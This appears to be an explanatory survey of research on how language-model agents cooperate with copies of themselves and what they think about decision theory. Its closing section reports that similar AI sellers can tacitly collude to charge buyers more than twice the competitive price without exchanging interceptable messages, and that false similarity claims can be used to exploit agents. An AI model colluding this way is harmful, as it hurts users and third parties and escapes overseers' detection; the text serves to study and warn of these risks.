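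In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Cuhel, Za and Panos separated the effect of playing against the same model from the effect of playing against someone whose choices are correlated with one's own. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. In some of these, according to Kundu and colleagues, a model learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as it did. When the other player's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of themselves. Their apparent loyalty to their own kind therefore came from expecting the other player to choose as they did.

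This fits Howard's example of two otherwise different programs that share one subroutine. A shared name matters only as evidence of such a connection. But the models didn't all respond to that evidence in the same way. Cuhel and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" increased cooperation in some model families and reduced it in others, which is unsurprising if the models differ, as philosophers do, on whether it is rational to cooperate in such cases.

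#### Finding out from experience

According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents in *A game theory for foundation models* have to infer how similar they are from complete records of play, either against each other or separately against the same scripted characters. In the second arrangement, the two agents have never played each other, so they have nothing to repay or punish. If they cooperate after seeing how similarly they treated the same characters, direct reciprocity can't be the explanation.

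In that paper, Meulemans and colleagues report that agents consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan their actions optimally. They explain this with their theory of embedded agents. By contrast, the earlier, randomly initialised neural networks of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues generally ended in mutual defection when each learned the best response to the other.

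A foundation model predicts its own actions as well as everything else, and a planner built on it can use its own action as evidence about the other agent's. A planner that treated the two moves as independent would not have this reason to cooperate in a single round. The result therefore depends on how the agents plan as well as how similar they are, so it is compatible with the finding that the models in *CoopEval* defected throughout.

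### Models' opinions about decision theory

Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked language models about decision theory directly, using a set of questions they compiled about problems like Newcomb's. Some have answers that can be checked, such as what a follower of a given theory would do in a complicated case. Others are about the model's own attitude. In one of these, two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma. One chooses first, the other chooses without seeing that choice, and the model has to say whether to cooperate.

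Kundu and colleagues report that this work was the first to find that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. They say Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. Tewolde and colleagues review evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. These findings need not conflict, because most of those dilemmas include no stated link between the players. With the standard payoffs, an evidential decision theorist also defects against a stranger, unless she has strong reason to think their choices will match.

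The trend may not support evidential decision theory, even if better reasoners are more likely to be right. Models that do well on questions with checkable answers seem at least to understand the competing theories, but the questions about attitudes have no answer key. Models have also learned from text in which philosophers and AI researchers argue for particular answers, so their preferences may reflect which arguments appear most often or how companies train them. A trend among philosophers would face similar doubts, and the survey in which more of them favoured taking both boxes hasn't settled the matter.

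The models' earnings can't settle whether an agent should cooperate with its copy, since both sides of that dispute agree that cooperating copies earn more than defecting ones. An experiment can show that Gemini compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and that GPT 5.4 mini doesn't. It could also show that an agent is wrong about how often others match its move. But if an agent's expectations are accurate, observing its behaviour can't show that it should have treated the other's move as fixed.

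### Cooperation at others' expense

The reasoning that helps two agents may harm others. In the original story, the two suspects' cooperation with each other hurts the prosecutor's case. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AI agents might collude against their users or third parties. They also warn that if many agents are similar, they could all fail in the same way at once, for example in financial markets.

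Kundu and colleagues' game between two sellers illustrates the first danger. Ordinary competition drives the price down to 2, but sellers who are similar enough both charge 5 in equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues count this as the cooperative outcome, although buyers pay more than twice as much. In the experiment, Gemini responded to similarity much as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek did too, except that it mostly undercut the other seller when the similarity score was 100%.

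Such sellers don't need to exchange messages or make an agreement, so there may be nothing to intercept. Each only has to believe that the other will reason as it does. Giving the agents different models or instructions might weaken that belief, but it would also remove a basis for harmless cooperation.

False similarity scores create the opposite risk, because someone who persuades an agent that it faces a near copy may be able to get it to cooperate and then defect against it. The responses to random coin tosses suggest that this wouldn't always require a convincing story. Kundu and colleagues therefore advise against using similarity scores that the agents can't verify.
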